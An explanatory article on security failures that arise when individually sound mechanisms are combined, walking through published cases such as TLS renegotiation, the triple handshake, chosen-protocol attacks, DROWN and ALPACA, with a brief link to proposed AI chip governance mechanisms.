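# Security failures when independently sound mechanisms are combined

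## What does it mean for sound mechanisms to fail together?

Most computer systems depend on several security mechanisms at once. A mechanism is a part of a system that enforces or proves one security property under stated assumptions. For example, one mechanism keeps traffic secret, another checks who is logging in, and a third proves which software a machine has started. Engineers usually design and test mechanisms one at a time and then combine them, a step computer scientists call composition. An interaction failure is a security failure of the combined system that occurs even though each mechanism meets its own specification. *Secure Protocol Composition under Dynamic Corruption* (Cremers, Pallas and Peltonen, 2026) states that composition is not secure by default, because an attacker can use the behaviour of one protocol, or knowledge gained from it, against another.

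These failures matter for AI policy because proposals for governing advanced AI chips would put several mechanisms on one device. Attestation is signed evidence from hardware about its identity, firmware or configuration. Licensing makes a chip's operation depend on a signed, limited authorisation. Metering counts how much computation a chip has done. No publicly known chip carries all three, so any account of how they might interfere has to rely on published designs and older systems.

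### Keys, challenges and signatures

The chapter *Protocols* in Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* explains the basics using the electronic immobiliser, which every new car sold in Europe has had to carry since 1995. The immobiliser uses an exchange called challenge and response. The engine controller sends a random number to a small chip in the car key. The chip encrypts the number with a secret key that only the chip and the car hold, and sends the result back. The car checks the answer and starts the engine if it is correct. The random number is called a nonce, a "number used once". Because it is different each time, the car can tell that the answer is fresh, and a thief can't start the engine by replaying a recorded one.

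In secret-key cryptography, both sides must hold the same key. Public-key cryptography gives each party a public key to hand out freely and a private key to keep. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. The private key can also produce a signature, which anyone can check with the public key. A message authentication code, the shared-secret counterpart of a signature, is a short tag computed from the message and a secret key. It shows that some holder of the key produced the message, though not which one, and that nobody has changed the message since. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, computed without a key.

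A protocol is a fixed pattern of messages built from these tools. Many protocols open with a handshake, in which two machines identify each other and agree on a temporary session key. The transcript is the record of messages exchanged in a run, and later messages can sign or authenticate it. *Environmental Requirements for Authentication Protocols* (Canetti, Meadows and Syverson, 2002) describes the standard assumption that a network attacker can read, alter and delete all traffic, may have allies among the legitimate users, and may get hold of old session keys.

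### Guarantees that rest on assumptions

A mechanism's guarantee always depends on assumptions. If only the car and its key hold the secret, and answers can come only from a key inside the car, the engine starts only for someone who has the key. In general, one mechanism provides guarantee G1 if assumption A1 holds, and another provides G2 if A2 holds. An interaction failure occurs when the second mechanism, working normally, makes A1 false. Both conditional statements are still true, so each mechanism still meets its specification. But G1 is no longer assured, and an attacker who notices can break it.

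Datta, Derek and colleagues formalized this idea in *Secure Protocol Composition*. Their proofs that a protocol reaches its goal rely on invariants, facts that must hold throughout every run, such as "every honest participant keeps its keys secret". Under the conditions of their logic, combining two protocols is safe when neither violates the other's invariants. In one of their examples, a protocol gains an alternative mode of operation. A participant may then start a session in one mode while answering a session in the other, using the same long-term key in both, and this may allow an attack that neither mode allows alone.

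Some guarantees hold no matter what else is added to the system. In *On Adversary Models and Compositional Security*, Datta, Franklin and colleagues give the example of a machine that acknowledges each message it receives. The statement "this machine sends an acknowledgement only after receiving a message" concerns that machine alone, so nothing added to the network can make it false. But the statement "if the sender gets an acknowledgement, the machine received the message" fails as soon as someone else can forge acknowledgements. Most useful security properties are of the second sort, because they involve inferring something about a distant party from a message, and that inference depends on what everyone else in the system can send.

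A1 is part of the specification, so formally, whoever broke it misused the mechanism. But A1 covers every other program that will ever use the same key or chip, and the designer cannot list those programs. Canetti and colleagues pointed out that most formal requirements, and the tools for proving them, dealt with one set of message flows in isolation and left out the applications that would use the resulting keys.

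### Two safe protocols and one shared key

Canetti and colleagues built an example around monitoring devices that a person must physically operate to show that someone is there, like a night watchman's stations. The monitor, A, and the monitoring server, B, each share a long-term secret key with S, a trusted machine that hands out keys.

A key-exchange protocol gives A and B a new session key K. The protocol is a hardened variant of a design that Needham and Schroeder published in 1978.

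1. A asks S for a key to use with B, and includes an unpredictable run number.
2. S creates K and sends it to A in encrypted form, along with a sealed copy that only B can open.
3. A forwards the sealed copy to B.
4. B picks a nonce and encrypts it under K together with a hash of a label. The label names the sender, the receiver, the protocol, the run number and the position of the message in the sequence.
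5. A returns the nonce, encrypted under K with a label of its own.

The run number is in effect A's challenge to B. Only A, B and the trusted S hold K, so a correct message in step 4 should mean that B has received the key and is taking part. The labels let A tell exactly which message should come next, and Canetti and colleagues consider this about as strong a requirement as anyone could place on a protocol itself.

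In the presence check, B sends A an unpredictable challenge, someone operates the monitor, and A encrypts the challenge under K and returns it. A correct answer shows that a person was at the device. The monitor does not inspect the challenge, which is reasonable because a random string has no format to inspect.

Now suppose the engineers let A use K as soon as it arrives, before the handshake finishes. The attack goes as follows.

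1. A obtains K from S. The attacker blocks the sealed copy, so B never learns that a run has begun.
2. The attacker works out the hashed label for step 4, all of whose parts have travelled unencrypted, and adds a nonce of its own choosing. It sends the resulting string to A, in B's name, as a presence-check challenge.
3. A encrypts the string under K and returns it.
4. The attacker sends this answer straight back to A as step 4 of the key exchange. It has exactly the form that B would have given it.
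5. A replies with step 5, which the attacker intercepts, and A records a completed handshake with a server that was never there.

The attacker has broken no encryption and never learns K. The presence check's guarantee also holds, since somebody did operate the monitor. The combination fails because the key exchange relies on A not encrypting a step-4 message under K for an outsider, and the presence check makes A do that.

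The engineers can repair this in several ways. They can derive two independent keys from K, one for the handshake and one for the application. They can make A wait until the handshake is over. Or they can have the monitor encrypt a hash of the challenge together with a note of what the challenge is for. The key exchange already labelled every message but the presence check did not, and Canetti and colleagues observe that the attack would have failed if both had.

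This example is invented, but published protocols behave in the same way. Blot, Dreier and Lafourcade, in *Formal Analysis of Combinations of Secure Protocols*, used the automated prover Tamarin to search for attacks on pairs of protocols that share keys. Two authentication protocols by Perrig and Song each passed six tests of authentication when run alone. When both ran together, the first failed all six, and Tamarin found each attack within eight seconds. These results do not measure how common the problem is, because Blot and colleagues took their pairs from earlier work that had looked for attacks. Guttman (2009), in *Cryptographic Protocol Composition via the Authentication Tests*, notes that for every protocol some second protocol undermines its goals, and that protocols in practice often share long-term keys. The second protocol may be one that nobody would deploy, but an attacker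 may also write one for the purpose, and Kelsey, Schneier and Wagner (1998), in *Protocol Interactions and the Chosen Protocol Attack*, showed that such a protocol can look very strong by itself.

### Side by side, in sequence and in layers

In *Vertical Protocol Composition*, Groß and Mödersheim distinguish three ways of combining protocols. In parallel composition, protocols run at the same time over the same network, perhaps with the same keys, and the danger is that one will accept a message from the other as its own. In sequential composition, the output of one protocol is the input of the next, as when a handshake produces a key and an application uses it. In layered composition, which they call vertical, one protocol runs inside a channel that another has set up, as when a browser opens an encrypted connection through a company's encrypted network link. The monitor example is sequential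 by design, but the early use of K also lets the two protocols run in parallel, which the attack requires.

A protocol can become insecure even when it is layered over a copy of itself. Groß and Mödersheim constructed a deliberately poor protocol to show this. The first message of its handshake carries a secret key, safely encrypted for the recipient. The second carries a session number inside an extra layer of encryption. When the protocol runs through its own channel, the channel adds that same extra layer to the first message, making it look just like the second. The recipient then mistakes the secret key for a session number, which exposes the key because session numbers are sent unencrypted. A tag inside the second message stops this attack. They became interested in the question because of a real attack on stacked connections under TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic.

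### Failures of other kinds

An interaction failure disappears when either mechanism runs alone, so separate tests miss it. It differs from a coding bug, which is a departure from the specification that correcting the program fixes, and from a weak component, which is inadequate by itself. The *Protocols* chapter describes two weak components. One is a car-key chip with a 40-bit secret, short enough for researchers to find by trying every possibility after seeing two responses. The other is an early South African electricity meter that compared each prepaid code only with the one before, so a customer could buy two cheap codes and alternate between them forever. Testing either device alone would reveal its fault.

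A failure caused by a changed environment resembles an interaction failure more closely. Keyless car entry assumes that any key that responds is near the car, and thieves defeated it with radio relays that carry the signal from a hallway table to the driveway. As in an interaction failure, an assumption became false, but the cause was criminals' new equipment, and no other part of the car's security was involved.

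Safety engineers make a similar distinction. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, note that accidents can happen when components all work but interact unsafely. Making each component more reliable does not prevent such accidents.

### Four sources of interaction failure

Interaction failures commonly arise from shared keys, missing binding, inconsistent interpretation, and shared state or hardware. A single attack often exploits more than one of these.

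The simplest case is two protocols that share a key. *Verifying privacy-type properties in a modular way*, by Arapinis, Cheval and Delaune, gives an example. In one protocol, a user sends her name to a server, encrypted under the server's public key so that eavesdroppers cannot identify her. In the other, a user sends the server an encrypted nonce, and the server decrypts it and sends it back. If the server uses the same key pair for both, an eavesdropper can submit the encrypted name to the second protocol and receive the name in plain text.

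A binding is a cryptographic link showing that two claims concern the same device, session or party. An early version of SSL, the forerunner of TLS, lacked such a link. To prove its identity, a client signed the session key and a challenge from the server, but the signature did not cover the strength of the encryption or whether the session was new or a reconnection. In the attack that Canetti and colleagues recount, the attacker breaks the key of a weakly encrypted session while it is still in use, then opens a new, strongly encrypted session with the server under the same key. When the server sends its challenge, the attacker passes it to the client, who is reconnecting to the old session and signs it. The server then treats the attacker's session as the client's, with whatever privileges strong encryption brings. The weak cipher was known to be weak, but the missing binding let that weakness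 compromise a session that used strong encryption. Later versions had the client sign a hash of all earlier messages (the transcript). Authenticating the transcript with the session key alone would not have helped, because the attacker already had that key.

Inconsistent interpretation means that two parties, or two protocols, read the same data differently. Abadi and Needham's *Prudent Engineering Practice for Cryptographic Protocols* (1996) gives the remedy as its first principle, that the interpretation of a message should depend only on its content. Blot and colleagues show how ignoring this principle allows an attack across two published protocols, Woo–Lam and Denning–Sacco. The attacker sends a participant a made-up session key and a timestamp in place of a nonce. The participant encrypts them, as Woo–Lam prescribes, which produces a valid Denning–Sacco message delivering that session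 key. They also found weaknesses in Woo–Lam by itself, but this attack uses only a step that the protocol requires. When they changed the model so that a key could no longer pass for a nonce, they found no other attack on the same property using Tamarin.

Shared state or hardware can cause failures even when the keys are separate. Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module, a tamper-resistant chip used for attestation. As the machine starts, each program records a hash of the next one in registers that allow additions but no deletions. The chip signs the registers, and a remote party compares the hashes with a list of approved software. Datta, Franklin and colleagues explain that this works only if unrecorded software can never add to the record. The original hardware met that condition. A later extension of the standard introduced an instruction, latelaunch, that starts an unrecorded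 program with full access to the chip. That program can add hashes of approved software that the machine never loaded, and the chip then signs a false record with a genuine key. Researchers found the flaw when they tried to prove that every instruction preserved the condition, and the proof failed only for latelaunch.

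## How did TLS renegotiation join two valid sessions into one attack?

A TLS connection opens with a handshake, in which the client and server choose algorithms and agree on keys. The record layer then encrypts the application's data with those keys. The server normally proves its identity with a certificate, a signed document that links a name to a public key. The client usually stays anonymous within TLS, and the user logs in afterwards with a password. However, the server may also ask the client for a certificate.

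Before TLS 1.3, either side could renegotiate by starting a new handshake on a connection already in use. *On the Security of TLS Renegotiation* (Giesen, Kohlar and Stebila, 2013) lists three uses for this: getting a fresh session key, changing the algorithms, and changing the credentials. Changing credentials helped with privacy because a certificate sent in the first handshake would reveal the client's name to anyone watching the network. A client could instead connect anonymously, then renegotiate and send its certificate through the encrypted connection. The Apache web server also used renegotiation to ask for a certificate only when a visitor tried to open a protected directory.

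The second handshake was encrypted with keys from the first but was otherwise ordinary. Rescorla, Ray and colleagues (2010) note in *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Renegotiation Indication Extension* that nothing cryptographically bound the two handshakes together. A client's first message to a server therefore looked just like a request to renegotiate.

### One order from two people

Marsh Ray discovered in 2009 that an attacker could exploit this. He and his colleague Steve Dispensa first reported the flaw privately to software vendors and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the TLS standard. They seem to have published because someone on an IETF mailing list had found the same flaw, according to *TLS Man-in-the-middle on renegotiation vulnerability made public* (Frantzen, 2009). Their paper, *Renegotiating TLS* (Ray and Dispensa, 2009), reported working attacks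 on recent versions of Apache and of Microsoft's web server.

Suppose that Alice is ordering a pizza online, and that Eve controls part of the network between Alice and the pizza site.

1. Alice's browser sends its opening handshake message, the ClientHello. Eve holds it back.
2. Eve opens her own TLS connection to the site and completes a handshake.
3. Eve sends the beginning of an order through that connection and leaves it unfinished.
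4. Eve now releases Alice's ClientHello, but sends it through her own encrypted connection. The site treats it as a request to renegotiate.
5. Eve passes the remaining handshake messages back and forth. Alice and the site agree on new keys, which Eve does not learn.
6. Alice's browser sends her order under the new keys. Eve cannot read it, but she forwards it.

HTTP, the language of web requests, is plain text. A request begins with a line naming the page, and then come header lines, each with a name and a value. In a simplified version of an example from Giesen and colleagues, Eve sends the following, with no line break at the end:

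```
GET /orderPizza?deliverTo=Eve
X-Ignore-This: 
```

Alice then sends:

```
GET /orderPizza?deliverTo=Alice
Cookie: account=Alice
```

The cookie is a string that the site gave Alice's browser when she logged in, and the browser attaches it to every request to show whose account to use. The server's TLS software decrypts both pieces correctly and gives them to the application one after the other:

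```
GET /orderPizza?deliverTo=Eve
X-Ignore-This: GET /orderPizza?deliverTo=Alice
Cookie: account=Alice
```

The application does not recognise the header X-Ignore-This, so it skips that line, including Alice's delivery address. It reads the rest as an order for delivery to Eve, charged to Alice.

Eve's handshake proved to Eve that she had reached the real pizza site and gave her and the site secret keys, but it did not identify her to the site. Alice's handshake proved to Alice that she had reached the real site and gave her and the site keys that Eve did not have. Both results were correct, but neither handshake proved that the same client had taken part in both. Alice had no reason for suspicion because she took part in only one handshake, and the site had none because a second handshake was normal.

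Client certificates did not prevent the attack. When Eve requests a page in a protected directory, the server holds her request and asks for a client certificate. Eve relays Alice's handshake, in which Alice presents her own certificate. The server then carries out Eve's request with Alice's authority.

The practical impact of the flaw was disputed. Wilson, in *TLS Renegotiation Vulnerability*, quotes IBM's security team as finding minimal impact for most websites, because major sites already put an unpredictable number in each form and rejected requests that lacked it. Wilson also reports that a graduate student, Anil Kurmus, used the flaw to steal Twitter login credentials six days after Ray and Dispensa published. IBM's argument covers only requests that need Alice's authority. But Eve can also begin a request in her own name, for example to post a message, so that Alice's request becomes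 the text of the message. Rescorla and colleagues describe a similar attack on email that puts a user's password where the attacker can read it.

### Tying the new handshake to the old one

The immediate advice was to switch renegotiation off wherever possible. For a lasting repair, Rescorla, in *TLS renegotiation issue*, proposed what he called "the obvious fix": binding each handshake to the connection around it. The IETF published the result in February 2010 as RFC 5746. (RFCs are the numbered documents that contain internet standards.)

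The repair, RFC 5746, reuses the message authentication codes that TLS already computed over the handshake transcript. Each side sends its code in a Finished message at the end of a handshake, and both sides now store the two codes, usually 12 bytes each. Every ClientHello also carries a new field, which is empty in a first handshake. In a renegotiation, the field contains the client's code from the previous handshake, and the server replies with both codes. If a value is missing or wrong, the handshake ends.

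In the pizza attack, Alice's browser is making its first handshake, so it sends an empty field. The server has already completed a handshake on this connection and expects the code from Eve's Finished message, so it rejects the handshake. Eve knows the code, but if she wrote it into Alice's ClientHello, the transcript would change and the Finished messages between Alice and the server would no longer match.

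Both the client and the server had to adopt the fix. A client that connects to an old server cannot tell whether it is under attack, because it sees only one normal handshake. It could refuse all servers without the extension, but that would cut off many that were safe because they never renegotiated. By July 2013, according to a survey that Giesen and colleagues cite, 82 per cent of websites using TLS supported the fix and 9 per cent still allowed insecure renegotiation.

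### Defining and proving secure renegotiation

Cryptographers had meanwhile proved that several of TLS's cipher suites (its combinations of algorithms) provided a secure channel. Those proofs covered a single handshake followed by data. Stebila (2014) points out in *Provable security of advanced properties of TLS and SSH* that these suites were still vulnerable to the renegotiation attack.

Giesen and colleagues extended the model so that one session could contain several phases, each made up of a handshake and the data that follows. Write Tᵢ for the handshake transcript of phase i, and Rᵢ for the record of encrypted data in that phase. In their strongest definition, renegotiation is secure if, whenever one party completes the handshake of phase n, the other party has

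- the same T₁, …, Tₙ, and
- the same R₁, …, Rₙ₋₁.

The agreement must hold even if the attacker has learned session keys from earlier phases, provided the long-term keys used in phase n are still secret. A weaker definition requires the same agreement only if the attacker did not learn an earlier phase's session keys while that phase was in use.

TLS without the repair meets neither definition. In the pizza attack, Alice's T₁ is her own handshake, but the site's T₁ is Eve's. TLS with RFC 5746 meets only the weaker definition, because the codes in the new field cover the handshakes but not the data sent between them. An attacker with the session keys could therefore alter that data unnoticed. Giesen and colleagues proposed adding a hash of the data to the field and proved that this would satisfy the stronger definition. Stebila considered the weaker guarantee good enough.

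The proof for RFC 5746 applies to any cipher suite that stays secure when its handshake carries an arbitrary extra string and its Finished values become public. Giesen and colleagues showed that one suite based on Diffie–Hellman key exchange meets this condition, but they did not show it for suites that used RSA encryption to transport the key, which were more common at the time. They also could not rely on a general theory of composition such as universal composability, because such theories treat each protocol as self-contained, and RFC 5746 puts a value from one handshake into the next.

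### The triple handshake

The model also left out session resumption, which shortens the handshake when a client returns to a server. In a full handshake, the two sides derive a master secret and use it to compute all their other keys. When the client reconnects, both sides can reuse the stored master secret with new nonces and skip the certificates. Each side shows that it holds the secret by sending a Finished message.

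In 2014, Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *Triple Handshakes and Cookie Cutters*, combined key exchange, resumption and renegotiation to get around RFC 5746. The weakness began with the formula for the master secret:

master secret = PRF(pre-master secret, "master secret", client nonce + server nonce)

PRF stands for pseudorandom function, a function whose output looks random to anyone who lacks the secret input. In RSA key transport, the client chooses the pre-master secret and encrypts it with the server's public key. The formula does not depend on the server's identity.

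This time Eve runs a website that Alice visits, and she wants to impersonate Alice at a bank that identifies customers by certificate.

In the first handshake, Alice connects to Eve's site, and Eve connects to the bank. Eve passes Alice's nonce to the bank and the bank's nonce to Alice, but replaces the bank's certificate with her own. Alice encrypts the pre-master secret for Eve, who decrypts it and re-encrypts it for the bank, so both connections have the same master secret. Alice still knows she is dealing with Eve's site. The two transcripts contain different certificates, so if Eve tried to splice the connections together now, the codes would differ and the RFC 5746 check would fail.

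For the second handshake, Alice's browser reconnects to Eve's site and resumes its session, while Eve resumes hers with the bank. These shortened handshakes contain no certificates, so Eve can forward every message unchanged. The two transcripts and their Finished codes are now identical. Eve still has the keys and uses them to send the bank a request of her choice.

For the third handshake, the bank asks to renegotiate and requests a client certificate. Eve forwards everything. Alice's ClientHello carries the code from the second handshake, which is the code the bank expects. Alice proves her identity, and the bank treats Eve's earlier request as Alice's. Eve does not get the new keys, but the bank already has her request.

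Resumption worked as specified, since it confirmed that both ends held the same master secret. The RFC 5746 check also worked, since both ends had the same codes from the previous handshake. But the check relied on different connections having different codes, and resumption gave two connections the same ones. Bhargavan and colleagues explain why earlier proofs had not revealed the problem. Most left out both resumption and renegotiation, one included only resumption, and Giesen and colleagues' model included only renegotiation. Another covered both, but relied on the application to handle a change of identity correctly.

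The attack falls between the two definitions that Giesen and colleagues had set out. The handshake transcripts match, but Eve knows the session keys and uses them to add data. Giesen and colleagues had proposed a hash of earlier data to counter a stronger attacker. That hash should have exposed Eve, because the bank's record would contain a request that Alice's did not.

Avoiding RSA did not necessarily prevent the attack. In Diffie–Hellman key exchange, the server announces a modulus p, a base g and a public value P = gˢ mod p, where s is its secret. The client sends its own public value, and each side raises the other's value to its own secret power. TLS let the server choose p. Eve passes the bank's P to Alice but replaces p with P(P − 1), and sends the bank g as the client's public value. The bank computes gˢ mod p, which is P. Alice raises P to her secret power, but since P² = P + P(P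 − 1), every power of P leaves the remainder P when divided by the new modulus. Both sides therefore arrive at the secret P, which Eve knows. A client could have prevented this by checking that the modulus was prime, but no mainstream TLS implementation ran a full check, because developers considered it too slow.

The attack had demanding preconditions. Alice had to be willing to use the same certificate at Eve's site and at the bank, and the bank had to request certificates through renegotiation. Few servers did so, though Bhargavan and colleagues found the practice among banks, certificate authorities and private-network services. Alice's software also had to accept the server's certificate changing from Eve's to the bank's mid-connection. The researchers tested browsers, mail programs and other clients, and the vast majority accepted the change without a warning.

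### Channel binding fails too

Resumption also undermined channel binding, a more general defence. Many applications run their own login exchange inside a TLS connection, and a malicious server can relay that exchange to another server. Channel binding is meant to stop this by having the application include a value from the TLS connection in its login messages, so that a login made over one connection won't work on another. One such value, tls-unique, is the first Finished message of the latest handshake on the connection.

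In SCRAM, a password login protocol for mail and chat servers, the client and server could each compute a message authentication code over the login messages and the tls-unique value. After Eve resumes matching sessions with Alice and the server, that value is the same on both connections, so she can forward Alice's login messages and the server accepts her as Alice.

PEAP, which many wireless networks use for logins, had a similar flaw. It combines a key from the TLS connection with a key from the password exchange inside it, so that only a device that took part in both can compute the result. To let devices move quickly between access points, PEAP has a fast reconnect feature that resumes the TLS session, skips the password exchange and replaces the password exchange's key with zeros. Eve relays Alice's login once but still lacks the key from the password exchange. She then uses fast reconnect,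 which requires only the TLS key, and the network admits her as Alice. The attack works only if Alice has first accepted the certificate of Eve's access point.

### A new master secret, then no renegotiation

Several browser makers responded by refusing any change of server certificate during renegotiation. That blocked the web attack but left SCRAM and PEAP exposed. The more thorough repair changed the master secret itself. Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2015), in *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Session Hash and Extended Master Secret Extension*, replaced the two nonces in the formula with a hash of the handshake so far:

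master secret = PRF(pre-master secret, "extended master secret", session hash)

The session hash covers both nonces, the chosen algorithms, the key exchange messages and any certificates. Eve's certificate appears in one handshake and the bank's in the other, so the master secrets differ even when the pre-master secret is the same. Eve can no longer resume matching sessions, and the RFC 5746 codes and tls-unique are unique again, as they need to be. If one side does not support the extension, the 2015 standard allows an old-style connection but restricts its use. For instance, the client must disable renegotiation and tls-unique after an old-style resumption.

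TLS 1.3 went further and removed renegotiation. *TLS 1.3 Handshake Protocol*, a guide to the standard, explains that the server must close the connection if a client sends a new ClientHello after the handshake. The current specification, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), also lists RSA key transport and server-chosen Diffie–Hellman groups among the features that TLS 1.3 dropped. Eve had used these two features to give two connections the same master secret.

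TLS 1.3 keeps some of renegotiation's functions as separate, narrower messages. One refreshes the keys, and another lets a server ask for a client certificate after the handshake. Identifying a client late can still cause confusion in HTTP/2, a newer version of the web's request protocol. HTTP/2 carries many requests at once over one connection, so it is hard to tell which of them a new certificate should cover. Benjamin's *Using TLS 1.3 with HTTP/2* therefore forbids these late certificate requests. HTTP/2 had already restricted renegotiation under TLS 1.2.

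### Applications or TLS?

Giesen and colleagues write that the 2009 attack was not strictly an attack on TLS. They blame applications that joined data from two phases and treated it as coming from one party. In slides, Stebila says more bluntly that applications misused TLS. There is a case for this, since TLS delivered each piece of data intact and its specification did not state that the client would stay the same across a renegotiation. An application that discarded unfinished requests whenever a new handshake began would have been safe from the pizza attack.

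But most applications had no practical way to do that. TLS was designed so that a programmer could replace ordinary network functions such as "read" and "write" with secure versions and leave the rest of the program unchanged. Rescorla and colleagues warned that many TLS libraries presented incoming data as a single stream of bytes, so an application might be unable to tell which bytes had arrived before a renegotiation and which after. It is therefore hard to say that the applications were misusing TLS. The repair also suggests that the fault lay in TLS, since RFC 5746 stopped the attack without requiring any change to the applications.

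Responsibility for the triple handshake attack is more evenly divided, because a client could have noticed the change of certificate and refused it. Bhargavan and colleagues showed that careful applications could be safe even with the older TLS. They wrote a 600-line web client library that allows only one server name per channel, and proved that it attributes requests and responses to the right parties. But their library ran on a verified implementation of TLS that reports every handshake and identity in detail. With the TLS libraries most programmers used, an application might learn of a new certificate only if it kept checking for one.

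Bhargavan and colleagues concluded that TLS and the protocols that run over it have to be analysed together, regardless of who was to blame. The 2026 specification still requires the designers of every protocol that uses TLS to specify when handshakes take place and how each side checks the other's identity.

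## How can one protocol or component be used to break another?

A cross-protocol attack uses messages or keys from one protocol, or one mode of a protocol, to break another. It can succeed even if the target has no flaw of its own and the victim has never used the other protocol. The triple handshake attack, for example, used three features of TLS against each other.

### A protocol written to break another

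In 1997, Kelsey and colleagues described the chosen protocol attack, in which the attacker writes a new protocol that uses the same keys as the target protocol. According to *Security Pitfalls in Cryptography* on Schneier on Security, given a secure protocol, they could build a second secure protocol that would break the first if both used the same keys on the same device.

Suppose a bank identifies its customers with a challenge-and-response protocol P, in which the bank sends Alice a random 128-bit number c and she returns her signature on c. Eve then writes a protocol Q for online shops, and Alice adopts it with the same private key.

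1. The shop sends Alice two random 128-bit numbers, s and t.
2. Alice signs a string made up of the label "Q", the shop's name, s and t. This proves to the shop that she is present.
3. Alice also signs t alone. The specification calls this second signature a receipt.

Q is secure by itself. The shop relies on the signature from step 2, which covers a label, a name and fresh numbers. The receipt cannot serve as that signature because t is shorter than any string Alice signs in step 2.

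But Eve could open a shop, start a login at the bank in Alice's name, and send the bank's challenge c to Alice as t. Alice's receipt is then a signature on c, which Eve forwards to the bank to complete the login. P is secure only if Alice never signs a bare 128-bit number except to log in, but in Q she also signs one to produce a receipt.

The same method works against many other protocols. Eve finds the calculation that P accepts as proof, then writes a Q in which Alice performs it on a value that someone else supplies. Even if the bank added its own label to everything Alice signs in P, Eve could write a Q in which Alice signs strings with that label. As in the monitor example, labels protect a key only if every protocol that uses the key uses only its own label, a rule known as domain separation.

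In a message quoted in Keromytis's *Re* (1997), Kelsey wrote that he had struggled to find a real case of one protocol interfering with another, but that people at the workshop where he presented the attack had since given him several. Canetti and colleagues note that Kelsey and his co-authors also built many realistic examples.

A protocol can break another even if nobody designed it to do so, as the two Perrig and Song protocols showed. Blot and colleagues also tested Gavin Lowe's corrected version of the Needham-Schroeder public-key protocol. It kept both participants' nonces secret when it ran alone. When another published protocol, SPLICE/AS, ran beside it with the same keys, their prover took eight seconds to find an attack that exposed one of the nonces. The authentication guarantees they tested still held.

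Protocols can sometimes share keys safely, however. Guttman and Thayer Fábrega (2000), in *Protocol Independence through Disjoint Encryption*, proved that two protocols cannot undermine each other's goals if their uses of encryption do not overlap, even if they share public-key certificates.

### DROWN: an obsolete protocol with a current key

RSA encryption is especially easy to misuse across protocols because anyone can alter an encrypted message in a predictable way. To encrypt a message m, the sender computes mᵉ mod N, where e and N are public. Multiplying the result by xᵉ mod N gives (mx)ᵉ mod N, the encryption of mx.

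Canetti and colleagues recount an old attack that exploits the multiplicative property of unpadded RSA. Eve intercepts the ciphertext mᵉ and sends the recipient (mx)ᵉ instead. The recipient decrypts it, sees nonsense and throws it away. If Eve can retrieve the discarded text, she can divide it by x to recover m.

In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that Eve can recover an RSA-encrypted secret if the server reveals only whether each decrypted block is padded correctly. In RSA key transport, a client pads the pre-master secret into a block m that begins with the bytes 0 and 2, then encrypts m with the server's public key (n, e). Eve can multiply a recorded ciphertext by xᵉ for many values of x and submit each result, which decrypts to mx mod n. Each time the server reveals that the decrypted block begins with 0 and 2, she learns that mx mod n lies in a narrow range, and with enough of these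 answers she can work out m. To prevent this, a TLS server that finds incorrect padding continues with a random secret, so the handshake fails later just as it would for any other wrong secret.

*DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) used SSLv2, a 1990s predecessor of TLS, to learn whether a ciphertext's padding was correct. SSLv2 used the same padding as TLS, and its servers also substituted a random key when the padding was wrong. But two features of SSLv2 defeated this defence. The server sent an encrypted message before the client had shown that it knew the key. SSLv2 also allowed "export" ciphers, weakened to satisfy US export rules of the time, in which only 40 bits of the key were secret. Eve can find a 40-bit key by trying every possibility.

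Eve sends the same ciphertext to the server in two separate SSLv2 connections and works out the key in each. The keys match if the padding was correct, because both came from the ciphertext, and differ if it was wrong, because the server made up a new random key each time.

Eve does this with a ciphertext she recorded from Alice's TLS connection. SSLv2 expects a shorter secret than TLS does, so she must first transform the ciphertext into one that an SSLv2 server will accept. This works for only about one connection in a thousand. To decrypt one connection that used a 2,048-bit RSA key, Aviram and colleagues needed to observe 1,000 TLS handshakes, make 40,000 SSLv2 connections and perform about 2⁵⁰ computational steps. The computation took under eight hours on rented cloud machines and cost $440. A bug in OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library, made a second version of the attack far cheaper.

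A server that supported SSLv2 could put TLS connections at risk if both protocols used the same private key, even when the browser never used SSLv2. The TLS defence depended on no other program revealing information about ciphertexts made for that key, but the SSLv2 server revealed such information. CIO's *New TLS decryption attack affects one in three servers* reports that security professionals had not regarded SSLv2 support on a server as a threat, because modern browsers would not use it. That reasoning considered only connections made over SSLv2.

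Eve could get the answers from a different server than the one Alice was visiting, as long as both used the same RSA key. Many organisations used one key for their website and mail server, so Eve could use the mail server to decrypt traffic to the website. In scans from early 2016, Aviram and colleagues found that 33 per cent of HTTPS servers (web servers that use TLS) were vulnerable to the general attack. About half of these accepted SSLv2 themselves, and the rest shared a key with a server that did.

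Metzger (2016), in *DROWN attack on SSLv2 enabled servers*, told administrators to update their software immediately, or at least to disable SSLv2 permanently. Updating the web server was not enough if an old mail server still held the same key, so an administrator had to find every machine with a copy. Browser makers could not solve the problem because a browser had no practical way of knowing where else a server's key was in use. SSLv2's successor appeared in 1996, but according to CIO, SSLv2 was not officially deprecated until 2011.

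### ALPACA: the right name but the wrong service

Separate keys would have stopped DROWN, but they do not stop the attack that *ALPACA* (Brinkmann, Dresen and colleagues, 2021) described five years later. Many kinds of server use TLS, including web, mail and file servers. A TLS certificate identifies a server by name, but TLS does not bind the connection to the service the client wanted. Nor does it protect the network address or the port, the number that directs a connection to a particular service on a machine.

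Organisations often obtain a wildcard certificate, which covers every name ending in, say, bank.com. Suppose Alice's browser connects to www.bank.com, and Eve redirects the connection to the bank's file server. The file server presents the wildcard certificate, which is valid for www.bank.com, so the handshake succeeds. Alice's browser then sends a web request to a machine that uses FTP, an old protocol for transferring files.

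In one version of the attack, Eve steals Alice's login cookie. She needs an account on the file server. She logs in, starts uploading a file, and redirects Alice's connection to the port where the server is waiting for the file's contents. The server stores Alice's web request, including the cookie, as Eve's file. Eve then downloads the file and can use the cookie to act as Alice on the bank's website.

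Eve can also run her own code in Alice's browser. Some mail servers repeat an unrecognised command in their error message. If Eve gets Alice's browser to send a request containing a script, the mail server may send the script back. A browser that tolerates the reply's odd format will then run the script as if it came from the bank's website.

TLS works correctly in these attacks, since it gives Alice an encrypted connection to a machine that is allowed to use the name www.bank.com. The flaw is in the browser, which treats any such machine as the bank's web server.

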